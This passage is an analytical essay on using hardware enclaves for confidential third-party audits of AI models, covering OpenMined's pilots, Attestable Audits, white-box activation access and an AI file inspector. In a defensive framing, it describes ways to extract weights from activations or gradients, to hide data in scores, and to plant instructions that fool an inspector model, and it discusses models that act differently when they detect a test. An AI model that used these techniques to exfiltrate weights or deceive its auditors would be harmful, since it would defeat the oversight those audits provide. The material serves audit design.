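OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute tested the process without putting any secrets at risk. It used GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's own test.

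The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Anthropic and the institute each kept their files on their own servers, alongside the mock versions. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation, then submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded what everyone did. The enclave then received the files, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher.

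With everyone on the same call, Trask and colleagues took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run this one test. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the other 96 per cent agreeing on what to do. The team considered the machine time an engineering problem that more money would solve, and thought research should focus on the time people took to agree.

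Half an hour is quick for an agreement between a company and a government body, but they were agreeing to put five public questions to an obsolete model. They would presumably have looked much harder at code that would access Anthropic's real weights. The figure also leaves out the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. The team listed that time as one of its measures but published no number for it.

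Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that the trial ran only a simple benchmark and that the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but owners of closed models usually keep the architecture secret as well. Participants also complained about the amount of technical detail. Several wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

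### The 2026 pilot on a Gemini model

Two years later, both sides used real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), that Google DeepMind had supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model. OpenMined reports that AVERI tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google could not see even the model's responses in either test.

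The model ran on one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a Google Cloud machine (type a3-highgpu-1g) whose main processor used TDX, Intel's enclave technology for whole virtual machines. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote private prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

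AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and had its own staff judge them. Human judging would have been hard to arrange inside the enclave. In the paper's general scheme, only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but here AVERI received the answers themselves, so it learned as much about the model from each answer as an ordinary customer would.

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but Trask and colleagues give neither the scores nor the number of prompts in it, and they identify the benchmark as version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave and could complete a test there. The public learned nothing from it about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. All the paper's authors work for organisations that took part, and Google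 was among OpenMined's early funders, so an outside account of the pilot would be useful.

Google also took less risk than the word "frontier", which all the partners used, might suggest. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to 17 June 2025, more than 14 months before the announcement. Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model even then. By October 2026, the UK institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It did so under the voluntary agreements that already give it early access to developers' models. A company may well agree to put last year's small model into an enclave long before it agrees to put its best one there.

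Like the 2024 team, Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind evaluations more than computing does, though they don't say how long either took. They hope that standard, automated checks will eventually remove nearly all of this work. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. For now, a second auditor who wants to run a different program on the same model needs a new approval. Auditors could save time by agreeing on one general program that accepts any list of questions and returns only a score. Each new auditor would then only have to upload a new list.

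### Attestable Audits and the transparency log

The eight steps do not show that the model in the enclave is the one the company's customers use. A company could load an especially cautious version for the audit and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that closes this gap. It relies on hashes, the fingerprints that enclaves use to identify software. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

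The protocol has three stages. Each runs in a new enclave and adds a signed statement to a transparency log, a public record whose entries nobody can change without being detected.

The optional prepare stage lets a company audit a smaller copy of a model that is too big for the enclave. The company encrypts the full model and uploads it. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely, then returns the smaller copy in encrypted form. It also publishes the hashes of both models as evidence that the small one came from the large one.

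In the audit stage, the company uploads the model and the auditor uploads her code and questions, which she and a regulator have already agreed on. The code runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and produces one aggregate result. The enclave publishes this result with a statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.

In the serve stage, the company runs the model for its customers inside an enclave. The enclave fetches the earlier statements from the log and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Otherwise it accepts a customer's encrypted prompt and returns the answer with another signed statement that links the model, prompt and answer to the audit result. If an audited model gave someone dangerous instructions, they could take the statement to a regulator as proof. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving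 car could use the same method to show in court that the car was running an audited model when it crashed.

OpenMined's procedure requires both sides to approve the code, so a company can refuse a test it dislikes. In Attestable Audits, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test without needing the company's approval. The company relies on the sandbox and the small size of the result to protect its weights. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place carries about 10 bits of information. The prototype's model had eight billion weights at about four bits each, or 32 billion bits, so a dishonest test could leak almost none of the weights in a single run. No protocol, however, can prevent the company from refusing to load its model.

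The hashes from the prepare stage show where the compressed copy came from, but not that it behaves like the full model. They are therefore not enough to support the claim by Schnabl and colleagues that a company can deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed copy is a valid approximation. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, though some of that gap came from other differences in the set-up. The two gave toxic answers at almost the same rate, 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. But if compression weakens a model, an audit of the compressed copy will underestimate the full model's dangerous abilities.

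Anyone can use the log to check that a particular model got a particular result on a test, but not whether the test was any good, because its questions are secret and the log contains only their hash. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks avoid the problem of models being trained on the test but introduce problems of trust. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this concern and suggest that an official body could accredit auditors, and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open than those that touch on national security.

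The log partly remedies this, because an auditor who has finished with a set of questions can publish them with her code, and anyone can then compute the hash and check it against the log to confirm that this was the test she ran. Until then, readers would have to trust the result, but an auditor who expected to publish would have a good reason to write a fair test.

Schnabl and colleagues also discuss running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose whose signature to believe. A forger would then have to break every manufacturer's hardware to fool everyone. But every enclave holds the weights and the questions, so a thief would need to break only one.

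### What a run costs

To test the protocol, Schnabl and colleagues ran the small Llama 3.1 8B model in an Amazon enclave with no graphics processor. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering summaries, general knowledge and toxic answers, and repeated the runs on machines without an enclave. They measured cost per token, a piece of text averaging about four characters in English.

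| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores on a smaller machine | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores on the same type of machine as the enclave | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction and conclusion wrongly put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. That figure is the ratio of $2.61, the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, to $0.12, the cost of a graphics processor. The enclave cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

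Very little of that comes from the encryption. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower than the ordinary processor. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a machine at twice the price and used only half of its cores for the model. Doing without a graphics processor made a much larger difference. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and a little over 8 minutes on the graphics processor.

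An enclave that includes a graphics processor should have far less overhead, but estimates differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times in a finished system. The papers on OpenMined's two tests both put it below 5 per cent. The 2026 paper takes this figure from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and the team did not measure the overhead in the pilot.

At the graphics processor's price in the table, an audit using ten million tokens would cost $12 without an enclave, $12.60 if the enclave added 5 per cent, and $60 if it multiplied the cost by five. In the prototype's enclave, the audit would cost $580 and take a single machine about 63 days. Even $580 is small next to the cost of the lawyers and engineers who have to agree on the audit, so the choice of hardware matters more for the time it saves than for the money.

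All these prices are for a model that fits on one graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential computing did not yet work across several graphics processors, and the Gemini pilot used only one, an H100. Trask and colleagues say their next step is linked clusters of enclaves, because the largest models now have more than a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fill the memory of more than twelve H100s.

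## Giving auditors access to a model's internals and training data

In the Gemini pilot, auditors received only the text of the model's answers from the enclave, which is what any customer gets. The same hardware could give them far more, because a program inside an enclave can read every number the model computes. The hard part is deciding what that program may send out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds solid agreement among academics that secure infrastructure can open models to deeper scrutiny, but also a gap between the auditing systems that are possible and those already in place.

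Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has been working on this gap. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, reviewed ways to let outsiders test a model's internals safely, and doubted at the time that enclaves would scale to large models. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out a later architecture that relies on enclaves and adds two pieces of software. An instrumentation interface gives the auditor's program a fixed set of commands for measuring the model, and an egress pipeline controls which measurements may leave. The aim is what Casper and colleagues called de facto white-box access, where the auditor can study the internals but cannot copy the weights.

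### Four ways to look inside the model

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists four functions that the interface would offer. The post is partly an advertisement, since McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, whose enclave product Pour Demain used.

Activation capture records the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text. An auditor who suspects that a model recognises when it is being tested could capture its activations on 500 test questions and 500 ordinary requests, then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

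An auditor could use steering to subtract the pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, then see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo Research cites the evaluation of Mythos Preview as a case where evaluators did this.

Input gradients measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. If a model refuses a chemistry question, the gradients might show that the refusal depends almost entirely on one word, which suggests that the model would answer a rephrased question.

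Some models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. A record of this expert routing might show that a model processes questions from a well-known benchmark differently from the same questions in everyday wording.

A standard interface matters because every company arranges its code differently, and an auditor would otherwise need the company to explain its model's layout before she could write her program. With a standard interface, she could ask for a classifier trained on activations from halfway through the model, and the interface would locate them. But if the company wrote the interface, it could make the interface return activations from a better-behaved model. The interface code should therefore be public, and its fingerprint should appear in the attestation.

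### Why raw activations give away the weights

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of weights. Call the list x, the grid W and the result y:

y = Wx

With a single weight, anyone who sees 2 go in and 6 come out knows that the weight is 3. The same trick works on a whole grid. If each list has d numbers, the auditor needs d pairs of inputs and outputs in which no input is a combination of the others. She puts the inputs side by side in a table X and the outputs in a table Y, and solves for the weights:

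W = YX⁻¹

If d is 8,192, the grid contains about 67 million weights, and 8,192 pairs determine all of them. The model produces a new pair for every token it reads, so a text of around 6,000 words could supply enough pairs. Real models perform other operations between the grids, and rounding makes the answer inexact. Even so, an auditor who could capture exact activations at any point in the model could copy much of it, piece by piece.

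Gradients leak information about the weights for a similar reason. If a simple model computes the score 3a − 2b, its gradients with respect to a and b are its weights, 3 and −2. In a large model, each gradient mixes the weights of many layers, but it still gives the auditor an equation that the weights must satisfy.

Activations also reveal a model's architecture, since the length of the list gives the model's width and the number of places where auditors can capture it gives the number of layers. Trask and colleagues include software that masks a model's architecture in the next milestone for double-blind evaluation.

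### What egress control can limit

The most dependable limit is on the amount of data an auditor can take out. As with the single score in Attestable Audits, a short result can hold almost none of the weights, so the owner doesn't have to foresee how an auditor might cheat. In a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per activation, a text of 10,000 tokens produces about 13 gigabytes of activations. The auditor wants a finding such as how often a classifier could use them to tell tests from ordinary requests, which is a percentage that fits in about 10 bits. Her program can analyse the activations inside the enclave and send out only the percentage.

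An owner can also round the numbers, but this does little on its own because the auditor can repeat a measurement with slightly different prompts and average away much of the rounding error.

Aggregation means releasing results for groups of prompts in place of individual ones. It has a well-known weakness. Suppose the auditor gets an average, m, over 1,000 prompts, and then an average, n, over the same prompts with one removed. She can recover the value for the missing prompt:

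missing value = 1,000m − 999n

The egress software can add random noise or refuse groups that overlap too closely, but it has to keep a record of what it has already released. That becomes harder when many auditors test the same model and could pool their results.

Finally, a person can review the results before release. A reviewer would notice a table that accidentally included raw activations, but probably not data that a dishonest auditor had hidden in the last digits of ordinary-looking scores. A reviewer who works for the owner would also see the findings first and might block embarrassing ones, so the agreement should list the grounds on which a reviewer can refuse release. Tlaie and Farrell also discuss throttling, which slows down the auditor's requests so that an attempt to copy the model takes longer and the owner has more time to notice it.

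All these limits make it harder to discover something by accident. An auditor can develop her methods on an open-weight model and then run them on the closed one, but she will learn of an unexpected pattern only if her program looks for unexpected patterns and the egress rules allow it to report them.

### Who has to trust whom

A threat model sets out who might attack a system and what they could do. The threat model for an audit of a model's internals has to cover at least an auditor who tries to copy the weights, an owner who tries to see the test or substitutes a safer model for the one being audited, and a machine operator who attacks the hardware.

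*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers three deployment topologies, or ways to arrange the machines and the parties. Each distributes trust differently, so that as many companies as possible can find one they accept. A simple way to compare arrangements, separate from the paper's scheme, is by who operates the machine.

| Operator | What the model owner has to trust | What the auditor has to trust |
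|---|---|---|
| The model owner | The egress rules | The enclave, to protect her test from staff who can touch the machine; the owner, not to switch it off |
| A cloud company or other third party | The egress rules; the enclave and its operator, to protect the weights | The same enclave and operator, to protect her test; the operator, not to favour an owner who may be a large customer |
| The auditor or a government | The egress rules; the enclave, to protect the weights from people who can touch the machine | The enclave's report of which model the owner loaded |

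Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. An owner would give up least by operating the machine itself, and the Gemini pilot came close to this. OpenMined ran the pilot on Google's cloud, so the auditors relied on the enclave to hide their prompts from Google, whose model they were testing. The 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK institute used a third party's cloud, Microsoft's.

### What Pour Demain has built

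*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the enclave layer "production-ready" and describes the instrumentation layer as a concrete design that has yet to be built and validated. It proposes a pilot facility limited to certain kinds of safety claims.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is more cautious about the enclave layer. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says the technology adds significant protection but has vulnerabilities, lacks security certifications, and is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. The views are compatible, since the working enclaves that companies can already rent may not be safe enough for their most valuable models.

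Some of the instrumentation now exists as well. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors. Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, and demonstrated some of the access controls. The Gemini pilot used only one graphics processor, so this run removes much of the earlier doubt about scale.

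The enclave made the instrumented model 33 to 38 per cent slower. The post breaks this down as follows.

| Set-up | Time without enclave protection | Time with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slow mode, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Slow mode, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The post attributes the whole range to GLM-5.1, but next to these figures it gives separate GLM-5.1 results of 6.7 per cent for the fast mode and 33.4 per cent with vllm-lens. So the times in the table seem to come from another, unnamed model.

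Most of the increase comes from the slow mode. The main processor has to send the graphics processor hundreds of instructions to produce one token. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The code in vllm-lens doesn't run during a replay, so the library switches the recording off. In an enclave, the link between the two processors is encrypted, which adds a delay to every separate instruction. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest that a redesigned library could use the slow mode only for the layers that an auditor wants to see.

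The percentages don't include the time added by the slow mode itself. An instrumented run in the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the 0.445 seconds of a normal run outside it. An auditor with a few thousand prompts could probably tolerate the delay.

Leakage is a bigger uncertainty than speed. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so its weights needed no protection, and the post does not report any attempt to extract them through the interface. It also does not report whether an auditor learned anything useful about the model. A better test would use a closed model and have a hostile team try to steal it with permitted commands. This may be easier to arrange now that Tlaie, who did Pour Demain's research, has moved to OpenMined, the group behind the Gemini pilot. OpenMined lists him as head of its AI-audits work from September 2026.

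### Retraining a model inside an enclave

None of the interface's four functions changes the weights, so auditors cannot use it to retrain the model. In the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, retraining restored the hidden abilities of the underperforming models. Retraining is harder to contain than reading activations, and it needs much more memory.

A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, while running the model uses one or two. Training a model the size of GLM-5.1 this way would take about 12 terabytes, the memory of roughly 85 H200s. Those processors would be spread over many machines, and Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters of that kind as still to come. An auditor can avoid most of this memory use by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged.

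Adapters reduce the memory problem but don't make the auditor's code safer. A dishonest auditor could write a training program that turns some of the weights into text and teaches the model to recite that text when it sees a code word. She could later collect those weights by asking questions that look ordinary. The owner could prevent this by letting her supply only the training data and choose a method from an approved list. That would exclude training methods of her own design, which are the main thing Charnock and colleagues' highest level of access adds to retraining. Alternatively, the owner could allow any program but strictly limit the size of the output, so that a model trained to recite its weights could reveal only a small part of them.

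Both sides also have to agree on what leaves the enclave afterwards:

- A score can leave safely. If a model answers 30 per cent of questions about pathogens correctly before retraining and 60 per cent after it, the public learns roughly what a thief could get out of a stolen copy.
- The retrained weights cannot leave, because they contain almost everything in the original model.
- An adapter is small enough to send out, but it carries some information about the original weights. An adapter that removes safeguards would also be a ready-made tool for anyone who had stolen the model.
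- The retrained model's answers may be dangerous, since the auditor was trying to bring out dangerous knowledge. The enclave would have to grade them, which is simple for multiple-choice questions. For longer answers it would need another model as the grader, and the auditor could not check that model's marks against the text.

When the enclave shuts down, the retrained copy disappears, so a second auditor who doubts the result has to repeat the training. To make this possible, the first auditor should record the hashes of the original model, the training data and the program, along with every setting. Two runs can still differ slightly, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

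### Searching the training data

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to show how an outsider could search a company's training data without receiving the data. EleutherAI played the company and kept more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, on its own servers. The UK institute supplied a private collection with a lot of sensitive information about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous pathogens.

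As in the 2024 trial, the evaluator used mock files to write and test a program, in this case a search. EleutherAI approved it, ran it on the real documents, inspected the results and released only a summary.

The program ranked documents by how often they used a search term, giving more weight to terms that were rare in the collection. In the table below, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search returned.

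| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search for RSV returned about 60 documents, of which only six or seven were relevant, and it missed two-fifths of the relevant ones. EleutherAI argues that the auditor only needed to know whether the data contained the material at all. A crude search is good enough for that when it finds the material, but the auditor learns much less when it finds nothing, because it may have missed the few documents that mattered. EleutherAI points out that large models can learn from a handful of loosely related documents.

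The evaluator could measure recall only because the dangerous documents were already known. Nobody will have labelled the dangerous documents in a company's real training data. An auditor could still estimate recall by adding some documents of her own to the copy she searches and counting how many the program finds.

The demonstration ran on the data owner's machines without an enclave, so the evaluator had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved program on the promised data. The group lists this as a problem to solve. An enclave could prove which program ran on which files, but not that the company had trained its model on those files. The company would need to show that with a reliable record made during training, such as a log of each data batch's hash.

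### An AI inspector that answers true or false

Keyword searches find only the words an auditor thought of, and many questions about a company's files require someone to read and understand them. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes giving this job to a language model inside an enclave. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British research agency. The model, called the inspector here, can read all the files but can give outsiders only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. An audit runs like this:

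1. The owner of the files limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the inspector may consult the files for each one, for example to 50.
2. The inspector starts in an enclave. Its code and instructions are public, and both sides check the attestation.
3. The owner gives the inspector a signed list with the hash of every file. If the owner changes a file later, its hash no longer matches and the audit stops.
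4. The outside auditor starts with a broad question. A language model on her own computer breaks it into small true-or-false questions, and chooses each one in the light of the previous answer.
5. The inspector lists, searches and reads files until it can answer. A filter blocks anything except the four permitted words.
6. The inspector and the owner both sign a running record of what the inspector requested and saw. The auditor gets the signed answers. The inspector's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the owner can open.

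The limit on questions also limits what an auditor can extract. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so for K questions:

information released ≤ K × log₂ 4 = 2K bits

The answers to 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to disclose a 256-bit encryption key. But a single "true" could reveal something a competitor might pay well to know, such as that a company had abandoned a training method. Rowstron mentions that owners could approve each question in advance, but this would bring back the veto that auditors want to escape. The time the inspector takes to answer could also leak information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this. At that rate, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

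To test the design, Rowstron chose 21 computer science papers with public code and treated the code as secret. The system had to decide whether the code did what the paper described, seemed to have produced the paper's results, was complete and tested, was of production or prototype quality, and had correct cryptography. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Seven of the 21 needed more than 40 questions, and the longest needed 54.

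The system did well when it compared papers with code. It answered yes to 37 of the 42 questions about whether the code and results matched the paper, and the other five answers looked correct when Rowstron checked them. For example, the code for a scheduling system called ALPS lacked the operating system changes its paper described. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong paper at random, all 42 answers were no, but this is an easy test because most wrong papers describe a completely different system. A more impressive result came from Rowstron's own prototype, where the inspector found that the draft paper described a limit on questions that the code did not yet contain.

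It was less reliable on the questions about quality and cryptography. These don't depend on the paper, so swapping the papers should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron puts this at less than 20 per cent, but it is 29 per cent.

Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, a coding assistant with full access to the files, check the original results. It disagreed with 11 of them, all on these same three questions. In three of those cases, it gave the same one-word answer but for different reasons. The system judged one project's code complete even though its source files were empty. In three other projects, it reported cryptographic flaws that the assistant couldn't find. The assistant and the inspector ran on the same Gemini model, so they may share mistakes that this comparison would not reveal.

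### Whether an auditor can trust the inspector

An auditor who uses this system no longer has to trust the company's claims about its files, but she does have to trust a language model's judgment of them. She receives a one-word answer without reasons, so she cannot tell whether the model made a mistake. The company can read the report containing the model's reasoning, but has little motive to point out a mistake in its own favour. I think a better design would also encrypt the report for a regulator or another third party to open in a dispute.

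The owner could also try to deceive the inspector by planting instructions in the files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the design can only deter this, because the inspector has to read the files. The owner has to plant the instructions before the audit starts, and they become part of a record that the owner has signed. Rowstron used two formal verification tools to show that an owner cannot obtain a valid certificate while keeping the planted text out of the record. To find that evidence, someone still has to suspect a trick and get a court to open the owner's copy.

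Rowstron suggests that the auditor could also ask the inspector whether the files contain such instructions, but an inspector that has already been fooled may well return false. If the inspector is an open-weight model, the owner can download it and test tricks on it until one works. Choosing the inspector at random from several models when the audit begins would make this harder.

The prototype didn't protect the files from everyone, either. Rowstron simulated the enclave on a processor that lacked the necessary support. The inspector also sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Google's servers. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise, and one of Google's competitors would be unlikely to agree to it. The paper's alternative is a small open-weight model that runs entirely inside the enclave but reasons less well. Pour Demain's run with GLM-5.1 suggests that a much larger model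 could now be used instead.

Even a better model could judge only the files it received. In the test, the inspector found no good evidence that the Sarathi-Serve code had produced the paper's results. According to the paper, the experiment scripts were in a different version of the code, which the inspector did not receive. A company under audit could exploit the same weakness by leaving out embarrassing files. To detect this, the auditor would need to know what files the company has, which is easier for an evaluator embedded in the company.

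## Checking what an enclave's certificate proves

The answers from Rowstron's inspector and the scores from a double-blind evaluation both come with a certificate, which is the attestation that the chip has signed. Suppose an auditor reports that a closed model refused 480 of 500 dangerous requests, and attaches the certificate. A regulator, a journalist or another auditor can do a lot to check it without seeing the weights or the questions:

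1. List the software that the certificate covers, from the firmware up, and look for gaps. A graphics processor needs a certificate of its own.
2. Find out whether anyone outside the company has rebuilt that software from its source code and got the same hashes.
3. Find out who verified the signature, and how they knew that the certificate was new.
4. Reject a certificate from an enclave in debug mode, which lets the machine's operator look inside, or from firmware with known flaws.
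5. Look for hashes of the weights, the test and the result. Without them, the certificate shows which software ran but not which model it tested.
6. Look for separate evidence that customers get the same weights, and that the rest of the product behaves as the tested model did.

### Measuring each layer of software

An enclave's guarantees hold only if its whole trusted computing base works correctly. That base consists of the chip, the firmware, the core of the operating system, the programs that start and manage applications, and the application itself. Trask and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one layer could expose the weights or the questions.

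When the machine starts, each layer hashes the next one before handing control to it. The chip collects the hashes in a report and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Correct hashes are reassuring only if the software is safe. For example, if an enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip had signed the report and change the program. Operating systems for enclaves therefore leave out remote logins, along with support for a keyboard and screen.

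The hashes also describe the software as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its own weights or test program, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would work only if the machine kept measuring itself during the test. An attacker who exploited a bug in the running program would not change any hash that the chip had already signed.

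### Rebuilding the software from its source

A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. Someone who reads the certificate knows that the enclave ran a particular package, but not whether that package copies the auditor's questions to a hidden file.

Reproducible builds solve this by connecting the hash to source code that people can read. The same source always produces the same file, bit for bit, so anyone can compile the public source and compare hashes. Ordinary builds often lack this property, for instance because the compiler writes the current time into the file. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

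*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains why every step of building an enclave's software has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the enclave. If the model owner builds the software alone, outsiders cannot rule out that the owner added a way to read their data, even if the published source code looks harmless. If the cloud company builds it, the model owner has the same worry about its weights. Where a step can't be reproduced, experts can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or both sides can accept a package that a third party has already checked.

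Even a reproducible build can contain bugs, and the tools that produced it may be compromised. If everyone downloads the same tampered compiler, everyone gets the same tampered program and the hashes match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that tools for building one type of enclave came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have altered them in transit.

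### Verifying a certificate with a fresh random number

Before sending her questions, the auditor generates a random number and sends it to the enclave, which has to include it in the signed report. If the company replayed an old report from before it altered the machine, the number would not match. She then follows the signatures back to the chip's manufacturer and compares every hash with the value she expects.

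The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor encrypts her questions with this key, so only that enclave can read them. Otherwise, someone could show her a genuine report from one machine and collect her questions on another.

In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, each party does all this for itself and nobody has to rely on anyone else's verdict. Someone who reads the result months later can still check the signature and the hashes, but because they did not supply the random number, they have to rely on the auditor or on a dated entry in a transparency log. They should also find out whether anyone has discovered a flaw in that firmware version since the test.

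The model owner makes the same checks before it sends its weights. It may store the weights encrypted and use a key service that releases the key only to approved enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the service's rules can decrypt the weights, and that an old enclave with a known flaw stays dangerous until the owner removes its access.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

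The processor's microcode and the firmware of its security unit are the lowest layers of the trusted computing base. Their source code is secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the manufacturer also vouches for the signature on the report.

They give two reasons to think the risk is limited. Every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot prepare a special version for one auditor. The signing key also depends on the firmware's version, so a machine can't present old firmware as new, and the auditor can reject any version older than one she chooses. Neither protects against a back door in every copy of the firmware.

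According to Trask and colleagues, the operator of the machine and the manufacturer of the chip would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. Collusion seems more likely in an audit than when the operator is an ordinary cloud company, because the operator in an audit may be the model owner, and large AI companies are among the chipmakers' most valuable customers. A graphics processor also adds a second manufacturer. The Gemini pilot relied on both Intel and NVIDIA, and help from either one might have been enough to expose the prompts.

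Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation on current chips, and Intel and AMD have responded that they did not design their enclaves to withstand such physical attacks. Anyone who checks a certificate therefore needs to know where the machine was and who could reach it. If it was in the model owner's data centre, the auditor's secrecy depended partly on the owner's staff. The model owner has the same concern about a machine in someone else's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, which strongly recommends confidential computing for models that leading state-backed hackers might try to steal. One of RAND's conditions is that the enclave includes protection against physical attacks.

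### The Gemini pilot against these checks

Trask and colleagues disclosed three ways in which the 2026 pilot fell short of their own scheme.

| Condition | What happened in the pilot | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can inspect the owner's code, or confirm that hidden parts call only permitted functions | Some of Google's code met neither condition, because replacing its proprietary functions was too much work for the project | Whether that code copied the prompts or changed the answers |
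| Outsiders can rebuild the operating system and get the same hash | Google publishes the source and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build needs private signing keys | Whether the version that ran came from the published source |
| Each party verifies the attestation for itself | Google's services signed and verified the report | Whether the report was true, if Google had wanted to deceive the auditors |

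The uninspected code matters most for the result because the prompts and answers both passed through Google's software. An auditor can use a hash to confirm which code ran, but can learn very little from it about what the code did if only Google has read that code. Google's server communicated through a type of connection that links programs on the same machine, which made a leak over the network less likely but did not rule one out. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

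The operating system is less of a worry because an auditor could confirm that Google had published the hash of her version for everyone to see. To give her an altered version, Google would have had to publish that version's hash too, and someone might have asked where it came from.

The third gap is that Google verified the certificate in the pilot while also owning the model and running the cloud. Its services could in principle have approved a machine that was not running the agreed software. With an enclave, a dishonest operator should need a chipmaker's help to do this. This is probably the easiest gap to close, since auditors could check the signatures from Intel and NVIDIA themselves.

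Google DeepMind (2026) announced that the pilot had kept the tests inside a cryptographic "box". The box protected well against curious employees and against accidents, such as a prompt ending up in a log and later in the training data, but much less well against a decision by Google to cheat. AVERI's choice was reasonable because the model was small and more than a year old, so Google had little to gain from cheating. An auditor who suspects a company of hiding something about its best model should insist on all three conditions.

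### The tested weights, the served weights and the whole product

Readers can easily mistake an attested score for evidence about the product that people use. The table separates three claims that a company might base on such a score.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
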